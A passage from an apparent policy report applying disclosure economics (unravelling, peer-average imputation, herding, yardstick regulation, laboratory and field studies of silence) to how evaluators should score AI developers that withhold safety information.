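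In Grossman's model, a legal duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, because even a monopolist reveals everything voluntarily. This holds only for statements that someone can easily check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond, and not for a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A seller who cannot prove quality may be able to guarantee against a visible failure, as a carmaker does with a warranty against breakdowns. A developer that cannot prove its testing is thorough might similarly accept liability for the accidents that good testing should prevent.

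### Reasons to stay silent

Unravelling does not work this neatly in practice, which leaves evaluators of AI developers with gaps to fill. The simplest reason is that reporting takes staff time and can help rivals or attackers. In a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, disclosure has a fixed cost, and firms stay silent when their news is not good enough to justify it.

Suppose that each of the nine developers loses the equivalent of one point by reporting. If all are silent at first, the average is 5, and developers 7 to 9 report because they still have more than 5 after the loss. The average of the silent developers drops to 3.5, so developers 5 and 6 report. It then drops to 2.5, so developer 4 reports. Developers 1 to 3 remain silent, with an average of 2. Developer 3 would also have 2 if it proved its score of 3 and lost a point, so it gains nothing by reporting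 and the process stops.

Higher costs keep more developers silent. At a cost of two points, developers 1 to 5 do not report. At three points, developers 1 to 7 do not, and at four points no developer reports. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes that Verrecchia later found that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. This may be an argument for standard tests with exact results, since a developer with a good result would then have more to gain from publishing it.

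The evaluator in this example is still right about the silent group's average. But reporting may also hurt some firms more than others. Suppose developer 8 would lose seven points by reporting, because the details would be useful to attackers, while every other developer would still lose one. Developer 8 stays silent, which raises the silent group's average enough that developer 4 does better by staying silent too. The evaluator gives all five silent developers a 3.6, less than half the score that developer 8's safety practices deserve.

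A firm may also stay silent because it has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. One explanation is that outsiders do not know whether the managers have the information.

Suppose instead that there are 27 developers, three at each score, and that one of each three has nothing to report, perhaps because its tests are still running. Reporting is still free. The nine developers with nothing to report have an average score of 5. Six others, with scores of 1 to 3, choose to stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from those nine. The average score of all 15 silent developers is 3.8, so a developer with a 4 gains by reporting and a developer with a 3 does not. If only one developer in ten had nothing to report, those with a 3 would report too, and the average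 score of the silent developers would be about 2.7.

In a later model, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received any information. An evaluator could use this by asking each developer a question that is easy to check, such as whether it has finished the test, before asking for the result. Dye's explanation for silence assumes that having nothing to report is unrelated to quality, so it does not excuse a developer that has nothing to report about testing because it has never tested. That developer should get the lowest score on testing.

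Unravelling also requires an evaluator who can tell that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that the basic model takes this to an extreme, because the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Evaluators with limited time should probably expect the same selective reporting from developers that choose their own topics. If a developer describes its five best practices, an evaluator should assume that the sixth is no better than the weakest of the five.

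Firms stay silent less often when the law requires them to report, but some still do. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying even when the law requires disclosure and punishes violations. A firm that expects a small fine, or doubts that the regulator will notice, may still prefer to say nothing.

Other firms' reports can also weaken a firm's incentive to report. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties that each hold information and try to influence the same audience. When disclosure is costly, under some conditions, each party reveals less if the others reveal more, and the audience can be worse off with more sources. When hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, each party reveals more if the others do.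 So lowering the cost of reporting may have a different effect from raising the cost of concealment, even if the two policies look equivalent for a single firm.

### Giving silent firms the reporters' average

In all of these models, the evaluator judges a silent developer by what is typical of silent developers. The peer average from the last section instead assigns a silent developer the average of those that report. For one set of answers, this is only a statistical assumption, but it rewards silence if developers expect the evaluator to repeat it every year.

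If all nine developers report at first, and reporting is again free and honest, developers 1 to 4 would gain by withdrawing because they are below the average of 5. Their withdrawal raises the average among those still reporting, which gives others a reason to follow.

| Developers reporting | Reporters' average | Developers that withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 5 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 to 9 | 7 | 5 and 6 |
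| 7 to 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 and 9 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | none |

In the end, only developer 9 reports, and the evaluator gives all nine developers a 9, although their true average is still 5. Developer 1, which hardly tests at all, gets a score eight points above its true level by staying silent.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that developers care only about their scores, know the rule and the current average, and face no penalty for withdrawing. It also assumes that the evaluator keeps applying the rule when almost nobody reports, which a sensible evaluator would not do. Real developers may report because a law or a customer requires it, or because their staff believe in it. Still, any developer below the average can gain from silence under this rule, and its withdrawal makes the remaining reports less representative. Even if silence was random before the evaluator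 announced the rule, so that the missing-at-random assumption was correct, the assumption would soon become false.

For a yes-or-no practice, one round of scoring is enough to push every "no" out of the reports. In the last section's survey, the peer average gave each of the four silent developers a 0.8 chance of testing before internal use. The one developer that honestly answered "no" scored zero and would have scored higher by not answering. If it stays silent next year, all the reporting developers will have the practice, and the evaluator will conclude that the five silent ones almost certainly have it too.

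Adjusting for size or country does not remove the problem, because each group of similar developers then has its own average, and those below it still gain by withdrawing. Deducting points from silent developers' scores helps more. If the evaluator gives them the reporters' average minus two points, developers 5 to 9 keep reporting. Keeping all nine requires a four-point deduction.

### Charging firms for silence

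*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) proposes using unravelling to tax pollution that a government cannot observe firm by firm. A firm can either prove its emissions and pay tax on them, or stay silent and pay a tax based on the average emissions of the silent firms. The cleanest firms come forward first, which raises the average for the rest and gives the next cleanest a reason to follow.

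They applied the idea to methane from oil and gas wells in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico. A tax that charged every well for average emissions would cut emissions by about 4%, because no operator could lower its bill by leaking less. A tax on each well's actual emissions would cut them by 80%. They estimate that the voluntary scheme would probably unravel completely, and so cut emissions by nearly as much as the direct tax. This suggests that a rule for silent firms affects what they do as well as what they report. A developer that expects to be scored at the peer average whatever it does has no scoring incentive to improve a weak practice.

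Their scheme requires the government to know the companies' total emissions, so that it can subtract the certified emissions and calculate the average of the rest. But nobody knows how much safety testing the AI industry does in total. An evaluator with the power to inspect could estimate the silent group's average by examining a few of its members at random, though with so few developers the estimate would be rough.

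Silent firms may also avoid the pressure to report by selling elsewhere. Cicala and colleagues modelled a similar charge on steel that rich countries import from Brazil and found that dirtier producers would shift their sales to markets without the charge. A poor safety score likewise has little effect on a developer whose customers ignore it.

The European Union has taken a cruder approach in its carbon charge on imports. Cicala and colleagues quote draft rules under which a foreign producer that does not prove its emissions is assigned a default value of the average for that product and country plus a mark-up. The mark-up works like the deduction in the nine-developer example and is meant to raise the charge on producers that stay silent.

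An evaluator can also score silence as zero, which requires no information about the silent group. The table compares the rules when each of the nine developers loses one point by reporting. All nine start by reporting under the two rules that use the reporters' average, and start silent under the other two.

| Score for a silent developer | Who ends up reporting | What the silent ones get | Their true average |
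|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the silent | 4 to 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Reporters' average | 9 only | 9 | 4.5 |
| Reporters' average minus 2 | 7 to 9 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Zero | 2 to 9 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring silence as zero brings in the most reports here, partly because the table assumes that reporting has the same small downside for every developer. If that downside were nine points for developer 8, it would stay silent and get a zero, although its testing is better than almost anyone's. A customer or regulator who read that zero as a sign of bad practice, when it reflected secrecy, might avoid or investigate the wrong company.

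Penalising silence more harshly also makes lying more attractive. If silence is scored at the peer average of 0.8, a developer without the practice gains only 0.2 by falsely answering "yes", which scores 1. If silence scores zero, the same lie gains it a full point. Grossman and Milgrom could ignore this because they assumed that firms cannot lie. An evaluator who penalises silence and cannot check the answers may get more reports but worse information.

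An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by grading developers on whether they report and recording its estimate of their actual practices separately. The grade can be as harsh as the evaluator likes, and the estimate for a silent developer could be a range or "unknown".

### Herding

Developers that do report may still *herd*, meaning that they match one another's reports or practices instead of acting on their own information. Economists have two main explanations for herding, and both can apply even when everyone acts rationally.

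Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, attribute herding to managers' concern for their reputations. In their model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Able managers tend to reach similar conclusions because they observe the same truth, while the others guess at random. A manager who disagrees with a colleague therefore looks less able, so the second manager to decide may follow the first even when their own information points the other way. If the decision turns out badly, both can say that others made the same mistake.

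A head of safety at an AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose most developers use a particular test for dangerous capabilities, and this person has evidence that it misses some of them. A different test might be better, but if the company switches and something goes wrong, the head of safety will have to explain why it did not do what everyone else did. Keeping the standard test is safer for the individual, and an outside evaluator will see one more developer that apparently thinks the test is good.

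The other explanation applies even to people who only want the right answer. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone has a very slight initial preference for restaurant A and a private tip about which is better. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour restaurant B. But the one person with a tip for A chooses first and picks A. The second person sees this, reasons that the first person's tip cancels out their own, and falls back on the slight preference for A. Everyone else does the same, so all 100 people choose A.

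Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed a similar model in the same year, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An *informational cascade* begins when earlier decisions outweigh anything one newcomer is likely to know, so newcomers ignore their own evidence.

Suppose nine developers decide in turn whether to adopt a new security measure that has a 50% chance of working. Each runs a trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier developers decided, but not their trial results, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two adopt the measure, the third will adopt it even if its own trial went badly, because two adoptions outweigh one bad trial. The fourth developer learns nothing from the third's decision, so it and all the later developers are in the same position and adopt the measure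 too.

With these numbers, the developers settle on the right answer about 75% of the time, which is hardly better than a single trial. If they had all published their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 90% of the time. When nine developers use the same measure, their decisions may reflect only two trials, though an evaluator might assume that nine trials support it. This is an extreme case of the small effective sample size described in the previous section.

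Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that cascades are fragile. The agreement depends on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse it. AI developers would therefore do more good by publishing the results that led to a decision than by publishing the decision alone. This would not help much with reputational herding, where the manager already has the evidence but is afraid to act on it. An evaluator could help in that case by crediting developers that explain why they departed from the usual practice.

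Reports can also match when developers haven't read each other's. Developers may hire the same law firm or consultants, and an adviser who writes a paragraph about access controls for one client will probably reuse it for the next. As with the shared template in the last section, the matching wording is weak evidence that the controls match.

### Copying and sound practice

Agreement between developers isn't necessarily a bad sign, because competent developers should converge on a practice that works. Each may discover that it works or sensibly copy another developer that has, and a good security measure is still good when copied.

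Whether copying misleads an evaluator depends on what the evaluator wants to infer. When firms report the same practice because they face a shared pressure, their agreement can be good evidence that a silent developer has the practice too. But copying weakens the evidence that the practice works, because most of the firms that use it have not tested it themselves.

An evaluator can look for signs that developers chose their safety practices independently. Developers that did so should be able to produce their own evidence, dated before they saw the others' reports. Their practices will usually differ in detail, since a company that lets anyone download its models needs different safeguards from one that keeps them on its own servers. If both describe identical safeguards, at least one has probably not thought about its own situation. Inspecting two or three developers would show whether the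 shared description is true of any of them.

Copying is also more useful when firms have several different examples to copy. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, argue that competition can help an industry learn because it keeps changing which firms lead. Imitators then see a variety of practices instead of only those of one dominant company. By the same reasoning, if every AI developer bases its safety policy on the market leader's, they will all copy its mistakes along with its good ideas and have no obvious way to tell the two apart.

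### Yardstick competition

Some regulators deliberately compare firms, most often local monopolies such as water companies, whose customers cannot go elsewhere. A monopoly that is allowed to charge whatever its services cost has little reason to keep costs down. To set a lower price, the regulator needs to know what an efficient company would spend, and the monopoly has an incentive to exaggerate that amount.

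Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price each firm receives should depend on the costs of other, identical firms. If nine companies each spend £100 million a year and each collects the average cost of the other eight, a company that cuts its costs to £90 million still collects £100 million and keeps the difference. The others have the same incentive, and once all nine have cut their costs to £90 million, customers pay each company only that amount. Shleifer showed that every firm would choose the level of cost reduction that is best for society. The regulator doesn't have to ask any company what costs are achievable, because it can infer them from the other companies' accounts.

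Giving a silent developer its peers' average resembles yardstick competition, and it gives the developer a similar reason to spend less on safety. The companies in Shleifer's model cut costs because what they receive does not depend on what they spend, and a silent developer's score likewise does not depend on its safety spending. That incentive is desirable only when the spending is waste, because other safety spending protects people. Regulators who use yardsticks for costs therefore also have to measure quality, which requires each company's own results.

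Even for costs, the method is vulnerable to collusion. If all nine companies let their costs drift up together, each one's yardstick rises and none of them suffers. They can do this without a formal agreement, although it is easier when there are few of them and they know each other well.

The companies may also differ in ways unrelated to efficiency. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences that the regulator can observe. Similarly, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a set rate for each group of diagnoses, so a hospital that does more heart surgery receives more. But a hospital whose heart patients are unusually frail will look inefficient if the diagnosis groups do not capture frailty.

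Finally, there may be too few companies. In a small group, one unusual company can shift everyone's yardstick, and the regulator has little data with which to adjust for differences. Common ownership makes the problem worse. If one owner has two of the nine companies, every £8 million it saves at one lowers the other's allowed revenue by £1 million. If it has two of only three companies, the same saving lowers the other's allowed revenue by £4 million, so the owner has much less reason to economise.

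### Water companies in England and Wales

The water industry in England and Wales shows how seriously a regulator can take the loss of a comparator. The government privatised the industry in 1989 as a set of regional monopolies, and the economic regulator, Ofwat, has compared them with one another ever since. *Water merger guidance*, issued by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in 2015, describes how Ofwat does this. Every five years, Ofwat limits what the companies can earn. For 2015–2020, it estimated the cost of supplying water from five years of data on 18 companies, then adjusted the results to match the performance of the best quarter. It also compared quality, rewarding or penalising companies for their customers' satisfaction relative to the rest of the industry.

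Water mergers have their own legal test because Ofwat depends on these comparisons. Oxera's *Water mergers* explains that the ordinary merger rules address harm to competition, while the water rules protect the regulator's ability to compare companies. Two water companies at opposite ends of the country do not compete for customers, so an ordinary review might find nothing wrong with a merger between them. Under the water rules, the CMA must consider whether having one fewer independent company to observe would weaken Ofwat's comparisons.

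The CMA's guidance describes several ways a merger between water companies could do harm. It may remove a company that performs well, which lowers the standard the others have to meet. It leaves fewer independent observations, so Ofwat's estimates become less precise and more sensitive to outliers. It may also remove a company that is valuable because it closely resembles some of the others or does something unusual they could learn from. The CMA declines to set a minimum number of companies because the harm depends on which one disappears, but it expects each successive merger to do more harm than the last.

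A UK government (2013) paper on the merger regime reports that an earlier inquiry, the Cave Review, concluded that these rules were discouraging mergers that might have been beneficial. At the time, any merger between water companies with a turnover of £10 million or more triggered an in-depth investigation. The Water Act 2014 relaxed this requirement. According to the guidance, the CMA can now skip the in-depth stage if a merger is unlikely to harm Ofwat's comparisons, or if the benefits to customers outweigh the harm. It can also accept remedies, such as a promise to keep the two companies' management and accounts separate so that Ofwat can still compare them.

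The CMA applied the test when Pennon, which owned South West Water, bought Bristol Water in June 2021. By then 17 companies were left. The CMA's *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited* (2022) found that the merger would have only a limited effect on the statistical performance of Ofwat's main cost models, and that the evidence on lost precision was mixed. But the merger could change the benchmarks, and it would materially change the estimated allowances for some companies, so Ofwat might allow them too much or too little. Pennon argued that Ofwat could regulate well with far fewer companies. The CMA did not believe Ofwat could do this without substantially rethinking its methods, and decided to refer the merger for an in-depth investigation unless Pennon offered an acceptable remedy.

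If losing one water company out of 17 can cause this much concern, comparisons among AI developers have a weak foundation. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies, and they differ from one another more than water companies do. Water companies also have to give Ofwat their data, so Ofwat loses a comparator only when two of them merge or one closes. An evaluator of AI developers loses one whenever a developer stops answering, and in effect also loses one when two developers adopt the same template.

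In January 2026 the government published plans to replace Ofwat with a single new water regulator. According to HSF Kramer's *Water White Paper* (2026), the government expressly acknowledges in the plans that the current system relies too heavily on industry-wide benchmarking and economic modelling. The new regulator would supervise each company based on that company's risks (Clifford Chance, *Reforming the UK Water Industry*, 2026). Under later proposals, it could also inspect companies' security measures without notice (Pinsent Masons, 2026).

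## Experiments on how people read silence

Unravelling happens only if observers treat silence as bad news. To find out whether people do, economists have run laboratory experiments in which volunteers play firms and observers, and have studied markets where facts that sellers had withheld later came out.

### Hiding a number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which a computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5 and shows it to a player called the sender. The sender either reports the number to a second player, the receiver, or sends nothing. Reporting is free, and the sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number.

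The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more when the receiver guessed high. An exact guess earned the receiver 110 units of experimental money, or 55 cents, and a guess that was off by two earned 57 units. The sender earned 110 units if the receiver guessed 5 but lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. If unravelling worked fully, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

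The main sessions had 324 players, about 71% of them undergraduates, who played 45 rounds with changing partners. Of these, 114 kept the same role and never learned how accurate the guesses were. Another 120 switched roles at random, also without feedback, and the remaining 90 switched roles and did get feedback. The table shows the results for the 120 who switched roles without feedback.

| Secret number | How often senders reported it | Average guess when they did |
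|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 78% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 93% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 93% | 4.8 |

When senders stayed silent, the hidden number averaged 1.80 and receivers guessed 2.28 on average, which was 0.48 too high. Receivers partly understood what silence meant. If they had ignored it, they would have guessed about 3, the average of all five numbers, and their actual guesses were 60% of the way from there to the true average. But someone who trusted the theory completely and always guessed 1 would have made a larger error than the receivers did, guessing 0.80 too low on average. This is because senders also hid many 2s and some 3s.

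Hiding a 1 helped senders by raising the average guess from 1.5 to 2.3. Hiding a 2 made almost no difference, and hiding a 3 lowered the guess by about 0.8. Senders mostly acted on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. After adjusting for the number drawn, Jin and colleagues found that senders were 24 percentage points more likely to report it if they expected silence to lead to a guess below the true number.

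A repeat with 212 people at New York University produced a similar overestimate, 0.45. Receivers might have guessed high out of kindness, because a low guess costs the sender money. To test this, 26 of these players guessed again against a computer that replayed an earlier sender's choice, so no sender would lose money from a low guess. Their guesses went up slightly, though the sample was too small to show much. Risk aversion does not explain the overestimate either. For players who kept their roles and got no feedback, the best guess about a hidden number was about 1.62, and even substantial risk aversion would have raised it only to 1.67.

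Guesses about hidden numbers fell much more among players who got feedback, by nearly 0.9 over 40 rounds. Without feedback, they fell by about 0.4 for players who switched roles and 0.15 for those who did not. Senders with feedback also reported more as the rounds went on, until they were disclosing almost everything. Experiments from 1989 and 1991 had also found that players start out too trusting of silence and improve as they learn.

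### More numbers, more complexity and more senders

An AI developer that skips one question on a safety survey has usually answered others. The contrast might make an evaluator suspicious. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half played a version of the original game with one secret number. The other half played with two, and the sender could report both, one or neither. Players kept their roles for 50 rounds and got no feedback.

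Senders reported 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time when they had two numbers, compared with 16.5% when they had one. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other was reported, but receivers were not. Receivers guessed close to 3 for a hidden number in both versions, although hidden numbers averaged about 1.8 with one number and 1.9 with two. These receivers did worse than the 120 people who switched roles in the earlier experiment, perhaps because they had never been senders and so had never had a bad number to hide.

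The senders in this experiment disclosed more because they wrongly expected receivers to be suspicious of silence. Developers might do the same for a while, but with feedback they would probably notice that evaluators were not marking them down for gaps. An evaluator that wants developers to keep disclosing more should state in advance how it will treat a skipped question.

Senders can also hide bad news in a report that is hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure* (2021), Jin and colleagues required senders to tell the truth but let them choose how complicated to make their reports. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting them. The receivers may have been naive about why a sender would choose complexity, or overconfident in their ability to understand it. Requiring every developer to report would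 therefore not be enough to inform outsiders if developers could answer a yes-or-no question with 80 pages.

Farina and Leccese describe an experiment by Sheth (2021) in which unravelling was still incomplete even though a receiver could compare the disclosures of two competing senders. In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, senders withheld more than the theory predicts even though the receiver was a computer and so could not be naive. The senders may not have followed the chain of reasoning far enough to see that they should report.

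Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) later made that reasoning easier. In one version of their experiment, players in effect decided one after another instead of all at once, and in another, disclosure cost less. Each change led to more disclosure, and when they combined the two, almost everyone disclosed. An evaluator could try something similar by keeping its questionnaire short and publishing a running list of the companies that have answered. A developer would then see its peers leaving the silent group instead of having to predict this.

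### When outsiders already have a hint

In all of these experiments, receivers knew nothing about the hidden number except what the sender chose to report. An evaluator who looks at a silent developer's peers has an extra clue. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) studied the effect of such a clue by giving receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's hidden information and varying the strength of the correlation.

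Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable. When a sender stayed silent, receivers moved their guesses towards the signal, so a sender could conceal bad news by staying silent when the signal was good. Receivers sometimes knew less than they would have without the signal, because it discouraged more informative reports.

This loss was greatest when the correlation was intermediate. A signal nearly unrelated to the truth hardly changes receivers' guesses, so senders gain little by staying silent and letting receivers rely on it. A very accurate signal discourages reports, but receivers can guess well without them. A moderately accurate signal still influences guesses enough to discourage reports, but it is too noisy to replace them.

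Peers' reports about AI safety practices are probably a middling signal of this kind, since developers' practices are related but far from identical. If so, an evaluator who announces that most developers test before internal use, and gives the silent ones the benefit of the doubt, could get fewer reports and a less accurate picture than one who made no inference from peers. The theoretical analysis in the previous section gave a similar result for developers who cared only about their scores. Chen and Jin's experiment shows that real people also respond this way.

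### Salad dressing, health plans and films

In real markets, researchers can rarely see what a silent seller was hiding, but a change in US law made this possible for salad dressing. Manufacturers could choose whether to print nutrition facts on their products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them to. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after this change.

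Before labels were mandatory, all the low-fat dressings carried one and most of the fattier dressings did not. A shopper who took a missing label as a sign of high fat would usually have been right. But unravelling had stopped partway, and the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the law required labels on all of them.

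That fall shows that shoppers had not known which dressings had the most fat, but not that they had been too optimistic about unlabelled dressings in general. Even shoppers who had guessed the average fat content correctly would have learned from the labels which dressings were worst and bought less of them.

Ginger Jin, who later helped design the number game, studied American health plans in 2005. The plans could volunteer for assessment by an independent accreditor, but many did not. Those that volunteered seemed to be trying to stand out from their competitors, yet disclosure was less common on average in the most competitive markets. This fits poorly with the simple theory, in which competition should give every plan but the worst a reason to report. The study was about the plans' choices, so it provides little evidence about how customers interpreted the missing assessments.

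Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, which is called a cold opening. Films that open cold tend to be below average. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings were associated with 10–30% more box-office revenue in the United States. Their companion paper puts the gain at 20–30%. Fans of films that opened cold tended to be disappointed, which suggests that some had not realised what the lack of reviews meant.

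An early version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found a gain of 15% in American cinemas but none abroad or in DVD sales. This pattern fits the explanation well, because foreign audiences and DVD buyers can usually find out what others thought of a film before it reaches them. The early version also estimated that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead about why a studio might withhold a film, roughly as far as people do in laboratory games.

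Studios do not choose at random which films to withhold from critics, though. They may withhold films whose fans would have come anyway, in which case the silence did not cause the extra revenue. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that selection may play a role. And if silence really raises revenue by 15% or more, it is odd that studios opened only 7% of the films in the early sample cold. The early version of the paper suggests that studios overestimate how suspicious audiences are. Some AI developers may likewise be reporting weak practices because they overestimate how harshly outsiders would judge their silence.

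### Regulators compared with students

A regulator's staff are expected to be suspicious, and they have more at stake than the 55 cents in these experiments. They also deal with the same companies for years, so they can compare a company with its own past. For example, xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, so an observer could ask what had changed. Players in the experiments could not make such comparisons because they faced a new, anonymous partner each round. If playing the sender helps people interpret silence, officials who have worked at a developer may also be better at guessing why one would keep quiet.

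College admission officers are a closer comparison than students, since they are professionals who judge thousands of applicants. Many American colleges have made it optional to submit scores from admission tests such as the SAT. NBER's *Test-Optional Policies and Disadvantaged Students* (2025) reports that about 46% of applicants to Dartmouth College withheld their scores, and that applicants with higher scores were more likely to submit them. In another study, covered by the trade publication Higher Ed Dive, students who withheld their scores had lower scores on average and later got lower first-year grades.

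A college can often work out the average score of applicants who withhold theirs, but may not want to use it. According to Higher Ed Dive, colleges that want applicants to believe a test is truly optional would have to commit to ignoring that group's lower average. This is close to assuming the peer average, as in the earlier sections, and it gives applicants with low scores the same reason to stay silent. Colleges may accept that silence to attract more applicants, but a safety regulator has much less reason to accept it.

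Colleges also get some feedback, because they see the grades of the students they admit, though not how the rejected ones would have done. A regulator gets even less, because it learns what a silent developer was doing only if it inspects the company or if an incident or a whistleblower reveals it. In the laboratory, feedback corrected most of the error, so expertise and long acquaintance may not help a regulator much if it rarely finds out whether its guesses were right.

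People may need fairly little feedback to improve. Over 45 rounds, the 120 players who switched roles without feedback each had to guess a hidden number only about eight times. If the players with feedback guessed about as often, roughly eight corrections were enough to improve their guesses a great deal. But they got those corrections within an hour or two, in a game whose rules never changed. A regulator that inspected one silent developer a year would need eight years to collect as many, and by then the earliest corrections would be about companies and models that no longer existed.

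Which silent developers a regulator inspects also affects what it can learn. If officials skip those whose peers report good practices, they will never discover whether they were wrong to assume that the silent developers' practices are good too. If they inspect only those they already suspect, they will find a lot of bad practice and may overestimate how common it is among silent developers. Inspecting some silent developers at random would avoid both problems, if officials record what they expect to find before each visit.

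## Field studies where estimates were checked against the facts

Researchers in some other fields get more feedback on their estimates than AI evaluators do. They have compared estimates of companies' carbon emissions with the companies' reported figures, and several banks' ratings of the same borrower with one another. Investigators have also read the internal messages of the banks whose estimates determined LIBOR, for decades the world's most widely used interest-rate benchmark.

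### Carbon emissions estimated from peers

Investors who want to avoid heavy polluters need to know how much each company emits. Kalesnik, Pioch and colleagues (2021), in *Investors Face Challenges with Corporate Carbon Emissions Data*, report that only about half of emitting companies voluntarily disclose their emissions. Commercial data providers estimate the rest, and many investors accept these estimates as good enough.

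These estimates depend mainly on a company's industry and size. In the simplest version, the provider calculates the average emissions per million dollars of sales among the companies in an industry that report, then multiplies this by the sales of a company that doesn't. If reporting steelmakers emit 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million dollars of sales, a non-reporting steelmaker with sales of $2 billion gets an estimate of 1 million tonnes. It gets the same estimate whether it has old furnaces that emit 900 tonnes per million dollars, which would make the true figure 1.8 million tonnes, or modern ones that emit 200, which would make it 0.4 million.

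Estimates like this can seem more accurate than they are. Imagine two steelmakers that emit 900,000 and 500,000 tonnes, and two software companies with the same sales that emit 10,000 and 2,000. If a provider gives each company its industry's average, the correlation between the estimates and the true figures is 0.93, but only because steelmakers emit far more than software companies. The estimates don't help an investor choose between the two steelmakers, because both get the same figure.

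The brief summarises a 2020 study in which Kalesnik, Wilkens and Zink examined data from four major providers. By their conservative calculation, an investor's chance of identifying the worst 5% of emitters is at least 2.4 times lower with estimated data than with reported data. For example, an investor who could identify 60% of the worst emitters from reported data could identify at most 25% from estimates. Kalesnik and colleagues think these are probably the best estimates anyone can make without information from inside the companies.

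An estimate based on peers makes an unusually bad firm look typical of its group. This is a serious weakness for AI oversight, because a regulator often most wants to find the developer with the worst security or the least testing.

The providers also sell ratings meant to capture companies' plans to cut emissions. The study found that these ratings did not predict changes in emissions. Anyone who rates AI developers on the promises in their safety policies should likewise check whether the ratings predict what the developers do.

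Estimated emissions may also have misled academic researchers. An influential study by Bolton and Kacperczyk found that US companies with high emissions had higher stock returns, perhaps because investors wanted compensation for the risk that governments would penalise polluters. Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) re-examined the evidence in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* and found that returns were correlated with total emissions estimated by a data vendor, but not with those that firms had disclosed. Their sample was 2,729 US firms, according to their summary for PRI, an investor network.

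The vendor's estimates differed systematically from disclosed emissions and were highly correlated with companies' financial fundamentals. If a vendor calculates emissions from sales, a company whose sales jump gets a higher estimate, and its share price will probably rise too. A researcher could then find a link between emissions and returns without any data on what the companies actually emitted.

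According to *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance* (2024), the link also becomes insignificant when researchers divide emissions by sales. Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that total emissions are the right measure of the risk, and Aswani and colleagues disagree. Even if Bolton and Kacperczyk are right, an estimated total would be no more informative about the company.

Researchers who study AI developers could make a similar mistake. If an evaluator fills the gaps in a table by assuming that large developers test their models and small ones do not, anyone who analyses the completed table will find that size strongly predicts testing.

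Researchers can check an estimate only if they also have a figure from the company, so these studies provide little evidence about companies that never report. If those companies are silent because their emissions are high, the estimates for them are probably even less accurate. Kalesnik and colleagues note that reported figures have problems too, because companies measure emissions in many different ways and may report in whatever way makes them look best. They therefore call for mandatory disclosure with audits. They suggest that, until then, investors could assume the worst about any company without reliable data, which amounts to giving companies that don't report a score of zero.

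### Several banks' estimates for one borrower

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under Basel II, international rules proposed in 2004, banks that meet certain conditions can use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan. The most important estimate is the *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower fails to repay. The lower the probability a bank reports, the less capital it needs, so a bank that is short of capital has a motive to understate the probability.

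A regulator cannot detect this by comparing banks' averages. If one bank reports an average probability of 1% and another reports 2%, the first may be understating its risks, or it may lend to safer companies. To tell which, the regulator would need to know everything that affects the borrowers' risk, including things only the banks know.

The comparison is much more revealing if both banks have lent to the same company. The company has a single probability of default, so differences between borrowers cannot explain why the banks' estimates differ. One disagreement might be an honest difference of opinion, but that explanation is harder to believe if one bank gives the lower estimate on hundreds of shared loans and the gap is widest where a low estimate saves it the most capital.

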